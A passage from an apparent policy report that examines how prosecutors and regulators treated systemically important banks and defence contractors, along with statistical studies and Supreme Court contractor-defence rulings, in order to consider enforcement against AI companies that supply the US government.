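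Emails in *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, show that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists recommended asking HSBC to plead guilty to failings in its money-laundering controls. On 4 September 2012, the specialists told other agencies on a conference call that the department was considering this. Britain's financial regulator, then the Financial Services Authority (FSA), was also on the call, and a Treasury official described the news as a "bombshell" for the British participants.

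Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and copied the US Treasury secretary. Osborne warned that prosecuting a systemically important bank could spread financial trouble and seriously harm economic stability, particularly in Europe and Asia. He also suggested that the United States was treating British banks more harshly than its own.

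On the next call, held on 11 September, the OCC said that a guilty plea would force it to decide whether to hold a hearing on HSBC's charter, and that it couldn't rule out holding one. The FSA called HSBC the second most systemically important bank in the world and said that even a threat to the charter could cause "a global financial disaster". The FSA did not argue directly against a prosecution. The Justice Department's leaders were still strongly considering prosecution, but wanted to understand the collateral consequences first.

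On 7 November the attorney general, Eric Holder, joined a meeting where the Justice Department offered HSBC's executives a deferred prosecution agreement instead of seeking a conviction. The department called the offer take-it-or-leave-it and wanted the agreement ready to announce within a week. HSBC took almost five weeks and won changes. In the first draft, for example, executives who failed a compliance review lost their whole bonus for the year, but in the final version senior executives "could" lose it. HSBC seems to have bargained harder because it had less to fear once prosecutors had given up on a conviction.

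The federal agencies were also racing New York's financial regulator, which had embarrassed them that August by settling with another British bank, Standard Chartered, before they did. A Treasury lawyer complained of the "almost alarming speed". The Treasury's sanctions office accepted the $375 million that prosecutors had proposed for the sanctions violations, although its lawyers thought there was probably more to find. A rival enforcer who worries less about wider consequences can therefore speed up a federal case without making it more thorough. State attorneys general could have a similar effect on federal cases against AI companies.

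### What Holder said and what the emails show

Holder came close to admitting the problem in March 2013, when he told a Senate committee that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". He said their size had an "inhibiting influence" on reaching settlements he would have found more appropriate. In May, after much criticism, he told a House committee that people had misconstrued his remarks. "Banks are not too big to jail," he said, and the department would bring any case it could prove beyond reasonable doubt.

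The 2016 staff report concluded that Holder had misled Congress. It argued that lack of evidence can't have been the reason for sparing HSBC, because the bank had admitted its violations and the specialists wanted a guilty plea. That argument is persuasive about the evidence but less conclusive about Holder's motive. Republican staff wrote the report about a Democratic administration, and the full committee did not adopt it, although Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department* noted that nobody on the committee dissented. The emails came from Treasury officials, who often relayed what they had heard from prosecutors. The Justice Department refused to hand over its records, so there is no document in which Holder gives his reasons.

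Even so, fear of the consequences was probably a major reason for the decision. The department's leaders asked about the consequences, received an alarming answer and then dropped the demand for a guilty plea. Holder's general remarks in March fit this sequence much better than his May clarification.

The fear that prosecuting a large bank would damage the financial system rested on little analysis. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, testified that the Justice Department had asked the Treasury how a criminal case would affect the financial system, and that the Treasury could not offer "any meaningful assessment". The most alarming forecast came from HSBC's home regulator, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had its own reasons to protect the bank. Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, reportedly complained to the Treasury that the FSA was regulating lightly at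 the industry's request.

The agreement did not reform HSBC quickly either. *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* reports that, several years into the deal, the independent monitor still found compliance far from adequate, and that HSBC's American investment bank had resisted the changes. Prosecutors nevertheless dropped the charges when the five-year agreement ended in December 2017.

### Guilty pleas with the damage arranged in advance

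In 2014 prosecutors tried a different approach. They demanded guilty pleas from two large foreign banks, but first made sure regulators would let the banks stay open.

| Bank | Criminal outcome | Payment | Limit on its business |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 2012 | Deferred prosecution | $1.92bn | No cap, but an outside monitor |
| Credit Suisse, 2014 | Guilty plea | $2.6bn | Little, after regulators' permissions |
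| BNP Paribas, 2014 | Guilty plea | $8.97bn | Some units could not clear dollars directly for a year |
| Wells Fargo, 2018 | None at the time; deferred prosecution in 2020 | $3bn in 2020 | No growth beyond its end-2017 size until June 2025 |
| TD Bank, 2024 | Guilty plea | About $3bn | US banks' assets capped at $434bn |

Credit Suisse pleaded guilty on 19 May 2014 to helping thousands of Americans hide money from the tax authorities. Its staff had used sham companies, destroyed records and delivered cash by hand, according to the Department of Justice's *Credit Suisse Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Aid and Assist U.S. Taxpayers*. In *Remarks As Prepared For Delivery By Attorney General Eric Holder*, Holder called Credit Suisse the largest bank to plead guilty in 20 years and presented the case as proof that no bank was above the law. But he said that coordination with regulators had been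 "imperative" and that the bank would "move forward". Bloomberg reported that prosecutors had obtained assurances from regulators, including the Fed, that Credit Suisse could keep doing business in the United States.

New York's regulator let Credit Suisse keep its licence, and the SEC let it continue as an investment adviser while it considered a permanent waiver. The Labor Department took longer to agree. Its spokesman said it was "not a rubber stamp", and it held a public hearing, but it let the bank's asset managers keep their pension status. Some members of the public had asked it to refuse as a punishment or a deterrent. The department replied in the Federal Register (2015) that the asset managers had not taken part in the crime and operated separately from the convicted bank. This reasoning is close to the test of present responsibility for contractors.

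The exemption lasted only five years for the units that Credit Suisse controlled, and it required them to undergo an independent audit every year, tell pension clients about the conviction and let most of those clients leave without a fee. A purchasing agency could demand similar conditions before granting a waiver to an AI company, especially the right to leave cheaply.

BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed to plead guilty six weeks after Credit Suisse did. BNP had moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, according to the Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. The bank fought the plea, offering to create a new subsidiary to plead guilty in its place, and the French president appealed personally to President Obama, Protess and Silver-Greenberg report in *BNP admits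 guilt, to pay $8.9-bn fine*. Prosecutors insisted on convicting the parent company, but they and regulators had worked for months to make sure it kept its licence.

New York's regulator, Benjamin Lawsky, did restrict the bank's business. He barred certain units from clearing dollar payments through BNP's New York branch for all of 2015 and required the bank to part with 13 employees. BNP Paribas (2014) told investors that the units would use another bank for those payments and that it expected no material impact on the clients concerned. The suspension was therefore more an expense and an inconvenience than a threat to the bank. But it showed that a regulator could withdraw a service from the part of a company that had misused it while letting the rest keep operating.

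The waivers also reduced the consequences of a conviction. The SEC gave BNP a temporary waiver on the day of its plea in New York's courts, over the dissent of one commissioner, Kara Stein. BNP had argued, among other things, that the 12 employees of an advisory firm in Hawaii would struggle to find new jobs. Stein had earlier worried that some firms were "too big to bar". In *Dissenting Statement in the Matter of Deutsche Bank AG, Regarding WKSI*, she pointed out that all 12 recent waivers of another kind, which let companies raise money with less scrutiny, had gone to large financial institutions. Only large companies qualify for that privilege, so the absence of small firms proves little. Her objection to giving waivers to repeat offenders is stronger, since Deutsche Bank was asking for its third such waiver in eight years.

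### Why large fines may not be enough

BNP's payment was a record, but Garrett notes that prosecutors labelled only $140 million of it a criminal fine. Most of the rest was forfeiture of money the bank had moved illegally. A court can fine a company up to twice what it gained from a crime, and Garrett argues that nobody outside the negotiations can tell how large BNP's penalty might have been.

A bank's importance limits the fine that prosecutors can credibly threaten. Suppose a bank can earn $2 billion from a crime and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. The fine must exceed $20 billion to make the crime unprofitable on average. If the bank could survive a fine of at most $9 billion, and everyone knows the government won't let it fail, its expected penalty is only $900 million and the crime is still profitable. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Nick Werle on Prosecuting Corporate Crime*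 describes this problem and Werle's argument that fines can't properly deter such a company unless prosecutors also pursue the guilty individuals. Garrett found that prosecutors charged individuals in only 23 of 66 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with financial institutions from 2001 to 2014, and that those charged were usually junior.

### Growth caps at Wells Fargo and TD Bank

Regulators later restricted a bank's growth instead of relying on a single large payment as the penalty. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, after widespread consumer abuses that included opening millions of accounts without customers' permission. Wells Fargo also had to replace four directors. The Fed removed the cap on 3 June 2025, after the bank had improved its governance and risk management and an outside party had reviewed the work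 (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

A growth cap is useful against a company that the public relies on, because existing customers keep their accounts while the company loses the new business it most wants. The company loses more each year as rivals expand, and managers can get the cap lifted only by fixing the problem. Wells Fargo took more than seven years, which suggests either the bank was in a very bad state or the pressure was weaker than it looked. The cap also did not prevent all later penalties. A letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed several, including a $35 million SEC fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest.

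TD Bank was convicted and also had its US assets capped. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money and to breaking the law on money-laundering controls. From 2018 to 2024 it had deliberately left about $18.3 trillion in transactions outside its automatic monitoring, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). The OCC capped the assets of TD's US banks at $434 billion and could make them shrink by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, if they missed its deadlines, according to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*. TD also needed the regulator's approval to open a branch or enter a new market, Global News reported.

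The Regulatory Review's *(Not) Prosecuting Financial Crimes* (2016) pointed out that a money-laundering conviction could have ended HSBC's US charter. TD admitted to that kind of crime and stayed open. TD is only the tenth-largest bank in the United States and poses a much smaller risk to the world economy, so its case does not prove that HSBC would have been safe. But the loss of HSBC's charter, the outcome feared in 2012, depended largely on a decision by the OCC, another part of the same government. Credit Suisse and BNP also survived their convictions. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 after customers withdrew huge sums, but that was almost nine years after its plea and followed a series of other scandals.

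A growth cap could hurt an AI company much sooner than a bank. By Anthropic's figures, federal civilian use of Claude has been doubling roughly every three months. If a regulator froze a product growing at that rate, after three months it would have half the use it would otherwise have had. A bank growing at 5% a year would take about 14 years to fall that far behind. Agencies would also feel the freeze quickly, unless the regulator capped only the consumer product. The requirement that TD get approval before entering new markets may be an even better model. An AI company that had harmed teenagers could keep serving its adult users and government customers, but would need permission before launching another product for children.

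### How AI suppliers differ from banks

An AI company is easier to replace than a giant bank. Other banks could clear BNP's dollar payments for a year, but nobody could have quickly taken over all of HSBC. The Food and Drug Administration replaced Claude within weeks, and even the Pentagon reported doing so within months. Prosecutors should therefore be sceptical of claims that an AI supplier is irreplaceable, although Claude nearly was on classified systems in early 2026.

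Trouble also spreads faster between banks. A bank can't repay all its depositors at once, so each has a reason to withdraw money before the others do, and the bank's failure can leave other banks with losses. The FSA could therefore plausibly warn that even threatening HSBC's charter was dangerous. An AI company's customers have much less reason to rush. If prosecutors charged the company, its models would still work, and worried customers could move to a rival over the following months. A court that suddenly shut off a widely used model could break thousands of other products at once, but it could avoid this by setting a later shutdown date.

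Examiners monitor large banks all year, and the Fed could cap Wells Fargo's growth without first winning a trial. AI companies have no permanent supervisor, and no US agency has a comparable general power to stop them from growing. Prosecutors or state attorneys general would have to negotiate a cap in a settlement or ask a court for one, then find people who could check that the company complied. But the lack of a regulator also makes a conviction less dangerous for an AI company, because it has no bank charter to lose. It would mainly risk exclusion from federal contracts, which officials can decline to impose or can waive.

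In the HSBC case, officials feared for the economy, while in an AI case they may fear for their own operations. The second fear is easier to test because an agency can list the systems that use a model and estimate how long each would take to replace, whereas the Treasury couldn't say what convicting HSBC would do. But an agency that warns prosecutors about losing its supplier is also protecting itself, and outsiders can't check the warning if the systems are classified. The Pentagon's declaration about Grok in the Southaven lawsuit has this weakness.

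The contrast is only partial, because governments use banks too. The New York Fed let Credit Suisse remain a primary dealer, one of the firms that bid for new government debt and trade directly with the central bank.

### Are AI companies becoming too big to fail?

If an AI company's collapse could damage the economy, prosecutors would also face the problem they faced with large banks. The possibility of such a collapse became a subject of public argument in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" to help finance data centres. Friar soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things badly wrong. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, ruled out a federal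 bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five major frontier AI companies and that if one failed, others would take its place.

People who worry about a bailout focus more on AI companies' finances than on their models. Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and chipmakers, cloud companies and lenders had plans that relied on such spending. If OpenAI could not pay, the losses could spread to companies that had never developed AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed the White House that month on whether taxpayers would have to rescue AI companies. Before a crisis, officials can easily promise not to rescue anyone, but the promise is much harder to keep once pension funds and banks are losing money.

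The Pentagon's break with Anthropic supports Sacks on one point, since the government still had AI after losing one company's models. But Anthropic stayed in business, so the episode did not show how a large AI company's bankruptcy would affect lenders and suppliers. The government's need for SpaceX's rockets would also make a failure by Grok's maker harder to tolerate, however many rival chatbots there are.

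A guilty plea or a moderate fine would not bankrupt a healthy company, so fear of bankruptcy is a poor reason to avoid prosecuting one. That fear matters more when the penalty is very large. BNP paid almost $9 billion and still told investors to expect solid results that quarter, apart from the fine. An AI company that relies on investors to cover its losses might not survive a fine that size, and its lenders would have a strong reason to tell prosecutors so.

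## What statistical studies find about government ties and enforcement

BP's fuel contracts and HSBC's place in the financial system seem to have influenced how governments treated the two companies, but individual cases can't show how often this happens. Statistical studies are a better guide because they cover hundreds of companies, but they rarely measure how hard a supplier would be to replace. Researchers instead use rougher measures of a company's importance, such as the value of its contracts, the share of its revenue that comes from the government, or its number of employees.

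### What agencies do after a fraud allegation

*Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) comes closest to testing whether agencies turn away from suppliers accused of wrongdoing. It covers 296 whistleblower allegations from 2000 to 2012. The whistleblowers had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. The researchers looked at each accused company's federal contracts over the four years around the filing date. Because the lawsuits began at different times, they could compare the change in an accused company's contracts with the change over the same period at companies not yet accused.

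Agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with accused companies, but they replaced about 14% of the cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones, mostly when buying services. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays whatever costs the supplier reports, plus a profit, so a dishonest supplier can inflate the bill. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier bears any overrun. After an investigation ended in a settlement, agencies cut the value of the company's contracts by about 15%.

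The lack of an immediate cut in business is weak evidence of leniency, because the government eventually declines to pursue most of these allegations. The later cut is more informative and suggests that buyers don't simply ignore misconduct, although the average company still kept about 85% of its business after settling a fraud case.

The study's main weakness as evidence about dependence is that the 15% cut is an average. An agency with 20 equal suppliers could reach it by cutting every contract by 15%, or by dropping the three suppliers it could most easily replace and keeping the other 17 unchanged. Only in the second case would the agency be protecting suppliers it needed. Another limitation is that the study covers fraud against the government, where the agency is the victim and has its own reasons to react. Switching to fixed prices protects the agency's budget but doesn't help people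 harmed by a supplier's chatbot.

### Tax inspectors and other regulators

An agency doesn't lose its supplier when the supplier faces a tax audit, so dependence should do little to discourage audits. *Targets of Convenience?*, an undated working paper by Gillette, Polk and Stinson, found that larger contractors get more attention from tax authorities than smaller ones do. It measured that attention from companies' annual reports, using how often a company discussed audits or investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and whether its doubtful tax claims ended in a settlement with the authorities or expired without a challenge.

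Across 3,612 annual observations, contractors whose contract revenue was above the median for their industry scored 19.7% higher on the first measure. On the second measure, the balance between settled and expired claims shifted by 5.1% of the amount in doubt, or about $15.7 million for the average company. Results were similar for companies that relied on the government for an unusually large share of their revenue.

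The paper's explanation is that contractors are convenient targets because they cooperate with auditors to keep the government's goodwill, and because the government can collect unpaid tax from the money it owes them. A company's dependence on the government can therefore make enforcement easier, even if the government's dependence on the company makes it harder. Both could apply to a large defence contractor, and most measures of "government ties" do not distinguish between them.

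The results for other federal agencies are quite different.

| Agency | Larger contracts | More reliance on contracts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | More exposure | More | More |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Less | Less | Less |
| Department of Justice | More | Less | Less |
| Department of Labor | Less | No clear link | Less |

These results are suggestive, but they measure how much companies write about regulators rather than how regulators treat them. Contractors might have less to report because they behave better to protect their contracts. The paper also compares contractors only with one another, and the average one earned just 2% of its revenue from the government. Its dates conflict too, since it gives 2013 as the start of the sample but reports results for years before 2009.

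*The Political Influence of Voters' Interests on SEC Enforcement* (Heese, 2019) reports similar leniency towards large employers, which are less likely to face enforcement action from the SEC, the agency that polices company accounts and financial markets. An earlier version, *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement*, found this even after allowing for the company's size, the quality of its accounts, its distance from an SEC office and its political contributions. In a 2015 post of the same title for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Heese proposed that this is because voters care about employment and governments of both parties have long helped large employers avoid big job losses.

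The published study also found that large employers in certain places were less likely to face enforcement action during presidential elections. This timing makes a political explanation more plausible, because the quality of a company's lawyers doesn't follow the election cycle. However, the period covered only a few elections, so the pattern could be a coincidence. The study is also about politicians who need companies to provide jobs, which is a different kind of dependence from an agency needing a product.

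Companies can also win lenient treatment through political influence, even if they sell nothing to the government. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?* (2022) reports that studies generally find that companies gain regulatory advantages from political involvement. Politicians can interfere in investigations, cut a regulator's budget or damage an official's career, according to Audit Analytics' *Is the SEC Captured?*. Large contractors often lobby too, so when a study finds that they are treated leniently, the cause may be their lobbying rather than their contracts.

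Investors seem to expect lighter penalties for important contractors. *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) measured how share prices reacted to press reports of investigations, indictments and suspensions over military procurement fraud. Prices fell significantly, but they fell less for the top 100 defence contractors than for others, even after controlling for company size. Investors had money at stake, so their expectations are some evidence. But they may have expected lighter penalties because the government needed those companies, because the companies had influence, or because one fraud mattered less to a company with many other contracts.

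### Pentagon payments to contractors with fraud cases

Congress has twice asked the Pentagon how much it pays contractors with a record of fraud cases. The Department of Defense's *Report on Defense Contracting Fraud* (2018) states that $334 billion went to 168 such contractors in fiscal years 2013 to 2017. Each had been indicted, convicted or fined for fraud, or had settled a fraud case. Two major defence companies received 76% of the money, about $254 billion.

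The same report lists only nine Pentagon contractors that the government suspended or debarred because of a criminal fraud conviction, and none is a major defence company. Their contracts had a net value of minus $1.5 million over the five years because the Pentagon cancelled work after the convictions.

That contrast exaggerates the leniency. The $334 billion includes money that contractors received before anyone accused them, and it combines payments to companies that settled with payments to companies that were convicted. The nine don't include contractors that officials excluded before a conviction, which the Pentagon says is often better because convictions usually come years after the misconduct.

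The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on Contracting Fraud* (2011) separates out the money contractors received after each fraud case, for the years 2001 to 2010. According to the totals in *Fraudulent Defense Contractors Paid $1 Trillion*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, more than 300 contractors in civil fraud cases received $573.7 billion, of which $398 billion, or 69%, came after a settlement or judgment.

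If the cases and the spending had been spread evenly over the decade, about half the money would have come after the cases. A figure well above half is not very surprising, because the Pentagon's budget grew over those years and it counted spending from each company's first case. The total still shows that settling a fraud case rarely ended a large contractor's business with the military.

The method also made large totals more likely for large companies. The Justice Department supplied company names without identification numbers, so the Pentagon had to search its contract records by name. It counted nothing for a company listed only as "Beck", because several contractors had similar names. But for a company listed as "General Dynamics", it counted contracts for the whole corporation.

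### What the exclusion counts leave out

Official exclusion figures would be more useful if they showed the size of the companies involved. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee's *Section 873 Report to Congress* counts 423 suspensions, 1,165 proposed debarments and 1,009 debarments in fiscal year 2023, along with 47 administrative agreements. It breaks these down by agency but not by company size, and doesn't separate companies from individuals. A company that an agency suspended, proposed for debarment and then debarred in the same year is counted three times.

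According to the report, debarring officials received 2,018 referrals in 2023 and declined only 56, though they can also put a case on hold. If large contractors get special treatment, much of it probably happens earlier, when someone decides whether to refer the case. The General Services Administration, which negotiates the government's AI discounts, received just ten referrals that year. It suspended nobody and debarred 16 companies or people.

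A contracting officer can also refuse a company a single contract by finding that it is not responsible. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Congressionally Mandated Study on Contractor Debarments for Violations of U.S. Labor Laws* (2022) notes that the government neither tracks nor shares these refusals.

*Suspension And Debarment* (Robbins and Nguyen, 2025), by two former debarring officials now in private practice, examines exclusions by company size. It uses the public exclusion list and counts each company or person once. Selected agencies made 258 exclusions in fiscal year 2025, down from 415 the year before and the lowest in the ten-year series. Small American companies still accounted for far more exclusions than large ones. Robbins and Nguyen generally count a company as small if it has fewer than 100 employees or less than $10 million in annual revenue, and they acknowledge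 that this involves judgment. Their series also omits the Department of Homeland Security, which made almost a third of all debarments in 2023.

Suspensions may have risen sharply since then, but mostly for small businesses. *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration suspended nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota at the end of 2025, and more than 1,000 companies from a programme for disadvantaged small businesses in January 2026. Suspension from one programme is not a government-wide exclusion, so these numbers don't belong in the same series as counts of government-wide exclusions.

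Wage violations are a better comparison for consumer harm than fraud is, because they hurt workers rather than the agency. The Labor Department debarred the company in only 2% of cases where it found violations on federal service contracts between 2014 and 2019, according to figures from Congress's audit office cited by Center for American Progress Action, an advocacy group. Some of the other cases may have been honest mistakes over small sums.

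Dependence does not seem to be the main reason for such leniency. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center cites the same audit office's finding that 417 Pentagon suppliers committed wilful or repeated violations of wage, overtime or child labour law between 2015 and 2019. They made up less than 0.5 percent of the Pentagon's suppliers, and members of Congress thought more responsible companies could replace them. Yet the Pentagon kept awarding contracts to companies with such violations. If replaceable suppliers also avoid exclusion after harming other people, an AI company could avoid it too, even if no agency needed its model.

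### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Fair treatment can look biased when there are many more small companies than large ones. Suppose that 5,000 small contractors and 50 large ones break the rules in a year, and officials exclude 2% of each group. The exclusion list then gains 100 small companies and one large one. Counting violations can also mislead. A company with 100,000 employees will usually have more violations than one with 50, even if its staff are more honest, so it will seem to escape punishment more often.

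Data on misconduct by contractors do not solve this problem. *Predicting Federal Contractor Misconduct*, a preliminary draft by Alford, Hansen and Hermis (2021), uses a database of 1,273 instances of misconduct by federal contractors between 2008 and 2016, kept by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. From 301 annual observations of 40 listed companies, the paper finds that some features of the company and of the agency awarding its contracts predicted misconduct. But the sample includes only companies that had broken the rules at least once, and the paper studies what predicts misconduct, not how severely the government punishes it. About two-thirds of the instances in the database (837) concerned matters such as labour and the environment rather than government contracts, so a debarring official who considered only contract-related misconduct would ignore most of them.

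Researchers can count only the misconduct that someone discovers. Government auditors examine many contractors' books, so they may catch offences that would go unnoticed at other companies. But an agency that needs a supplier may prefer not to investigate it. A low number of cases could therefore mean either that contractors behave well or that agencies avoid investigating them.

Prosecutors also choose their cases for reasons unrelated to dependence. Heese (2020) found that the Justice Department is more likely to join a whistleblower's case when it has a better chance of winning and more money to recover. A large contractor is an attractive target because it can pay more, but it can also hire lawyers who make the case harder to win. Researchers could mistake the first effect for harshness towards companies the government needs, or the second for leniency.

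When a case settles, the penalty doesn't show what prosecutors would otherwise have sought. HSBC's $1.9 billion would look severe in a table of penalties, but the Justice Department's own specialists had wanted a guilty plea, which is known only from officials' emails.

A better study would compare how officials treated a supplier before and after it became easier to replace for reasons unrelated to its conduct. For example, the Air Force gained an alternative to Boeing and Lockheed's joint launch venture when it certified SpaceX in 2015. Researchers could study that case and other markets where a new competitor arrived. If penalties became more severe once the government had an alternative, that would be much stronger evidence that dependence had held officials back.

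### How far the figures apply to AI suppliers

Large suppliers usually keep most of their government business after fraud cases, and officials exclude them much less often than small ones. No study has shown how much of this happens because the government needs the large suppliers. The findings on tax audits and on contract cuts after settlements make it unlikely that contractors are generally immune from enforcement.

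AI companies would be hard to fit into most of these studies. For example, ranking suppliers by civilian contract revenue in 2025 would have put OpenAI and Anthropic near the bottom because their offers were nearly free.

Heese's explanation for the SEC's leniency may also apply less to AI developers, which employ few people relative to their value. Their data centres could still give politicians an economic reason to protect them, as xAI's did in Mississippi.

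There are also too few frontier AI suppliers for a study of this kind. The Pentagon signed its 2025 agreements with four suppliers. By the following spring, two of them, xAI and Anthropic, had opposite relations with the president.

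## Legal defences a company gains by working for the government

Injured families and state attorneys general can sue an AI company without federal permission, so an agency's fear of losing its supplier should not stop them. But a company that built what the government ordered, or did what the government told it to do, has defences that an ordinary manufacturer lacks, and it can use them even if no official wants to be lenient. Between February and April 2026, the Supreme Court decided three cases about suits against contractors, and the contractors lost two.

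### Boyle and the helicopter hatch

In April 1983 David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000. In the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that state law can't make a contractor pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

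1. The government approved "reasonably precise specifications".
2. The equipment met those specifications.
3. The supplier told the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning starts from the government's own immunity. People can sue the United States for many kinds of negligence by its employees, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. Choosing a military design is such a decision because it can mean trading safety for combat effectiveness. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a suit against the manufacturer would let a jury second-guess the same decision. The first two conditions ensure that an official considered the feature, and the third removes the supplier's incentive to hide a danger.

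The Court rejected a stricter rule that would have denied the defence to contractors that played a real part in the design, unless they had warned of the risks and pointed out safer alternatives. An AI company could therefore design a model by itself and still qualify for the defence if an official considered the dangerous feature and approved it.

Scalia also gave two examples where the defence would normally fail. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatches open. If the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, a state can still require a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both requirements. Most agencies buy AI much as they would buy those stock helicopters.

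Courts disagree about whether *Boyle* covers civilian purchases. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) reports that three federal appeals courts have applied it to civilian contracts, including the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has generally limited it to military equipment. A company that sells a chatbot to a civilian agency might therefore be able to raise the defence in a federal court in Florida but not in one in California.

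*Boyle* displaces only state law, so it would not help xAI against the NAACP's claim over the Southaven turbines, which rests on the federal Clean Air Act.

### Contractors that follow instructions

An older defence protects contractors that carry out lawful orders. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government washed away 95 acres of a landowner's property. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had done what the government asked. This defence covers services as well as products. OpenAI might use it if someone sued over work its engineers did for the military on an officer's lawful orders.

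The Court limited the defence in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016). The Navy had hired a marketing company to send recruiting texts to young adults who had agreed to receive them. A man who said he had never agreed sued the company. The Court held that a contractor loses its protection if it breaks both federal law and the government's explicit instructions.

*GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on 25 February 2026, concerned when a contractor can appeal a judge's rejection of this defence. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees sued over a policy that made them clean common areas under threat of solitary confinement, and over a work programme that paid $1 a day. In 2022 the trial judge found that GEO had gone far beyond what the immigration agency required, and GEO tried to appeal before trial.

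All nine justices agreed that GEO, an ICE contractor, could not appeal immediately. As Mann explained in *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal* (2026), the majority distinguished an immunity, which spares a defendant the trial, from a defence, which only lets it win the case. The *Yearsley* ruling gives contractors a defence. Sovereign immunity belongs to the government alone, and contractors do not acquire it by working under a government contract.

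This should matter a great deal to plaintiffs with little money. GEO's attempt to appeal took more than three years, and a company that could appeal this way in every case could wear out many families before they saw any internal documents. According to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*, the federal government supported the detainees against its own contractor, so it doesn't always back its suppliers.

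### The Bagram bombing

Two months later, the government did back its contractor, Fluor, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The case arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield, a US base in Afghanistan where Fluor provided services. The bomber worked for a Fluor subcontractor. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when the bomb went off. The Army's investigation mainly blamed Fluor, which had let the bomber borrow tools he didn't need and walk around unsupervised for nearly an hour.

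A lower court had dismissed Hencely's suit under a rule that protected contractors working under military command in wartime, even if they had disobeyed the military. The government proposed a similar rule for any suit that arose from combat activities and from work within the scope of the contract. On 22 April the Supreme Court rejected both rules by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing the plaintiff is complaining about.

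Thomas also wrote that, unless a statute provides otherwise, states can regulate contractors "on the same terms as any private company", even if this adds to the cost of federal work. He cited a Second World War case in which the Court let a state enforce its milk prices against a company supplying soldiers on a military base. A state could presumably enforce its consumer protection law against an AI supplier on the same basis. After *Hencely*, a company can't defeat a state-law claim merely by showing that soldiers use its model.

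Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, so lawyers might question commanders and demand sensitive documents, and a jury might end up judging the commanders' decisions. This concern is fair, and it would probably be worse with an AI targeting system, because the developer would have a strong reason to blame the officer who relied on the system's advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) sets out ways Congress could still change the rule, including overturning *Hencely* by statute and restricting contractors' protection further. The Court did not decide whether Fluor was liable and sent the case back to the lower courts.

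### Moving a suit out of state court

Contractors won the third case, the Supreme Court's *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026). A federal statute lets a company move a suit from state to federal court if the company was acting under a federal officer, the suit relates to that work, and the company has a plausible federal defence. Plaquemines Parish in Louisiana had sued Chevron over coastal oil production dating back to the Second World War. Chevron's wartime contract was to refine aviation fuel and did not specify how to obtain crude oil. All eight justices who took part still agreed that the suit belonged in federal court, and the majority reasoned that Chevron's drilling was closely connected with its refining.

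If neighbours sued an AI company in state court over a data centre that ran a military model, the company could similarly argue that the model needed electricity just as aviation fuel needed crude oil. A suit over a teenager's conversations with a public chatbot has a much weaker connection to federal work.

A company that moves a case to another court still has to defend it, but E&E News' *Chevron’s Supreme Court win offers oil industry easier path to friendlier courts* notes that the move can delay proceedings and give the company a court it prefers.

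### Two invented cases under Boyle

Suppose a 16-year-old harms himself after months of conversation with a public chatbot. The company designed it to remember what users confide in it and to keep conversations going as long as possible. A federal health agency uses the same chatbot to draft letters. The boy's parents sue under state law, claiming the design was defective, and the company argues in its defence that it is a government contractor.

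The defence should fail on the first condition. The agency bought a standard product, and no official asked for a chatbot that kept teenagers talking. The agency may have set precise requirements for security and reliability, but as with the air conditioner's cooling capacity, the company could have met them while also protecting children. The boy also wasn't using the government's version.

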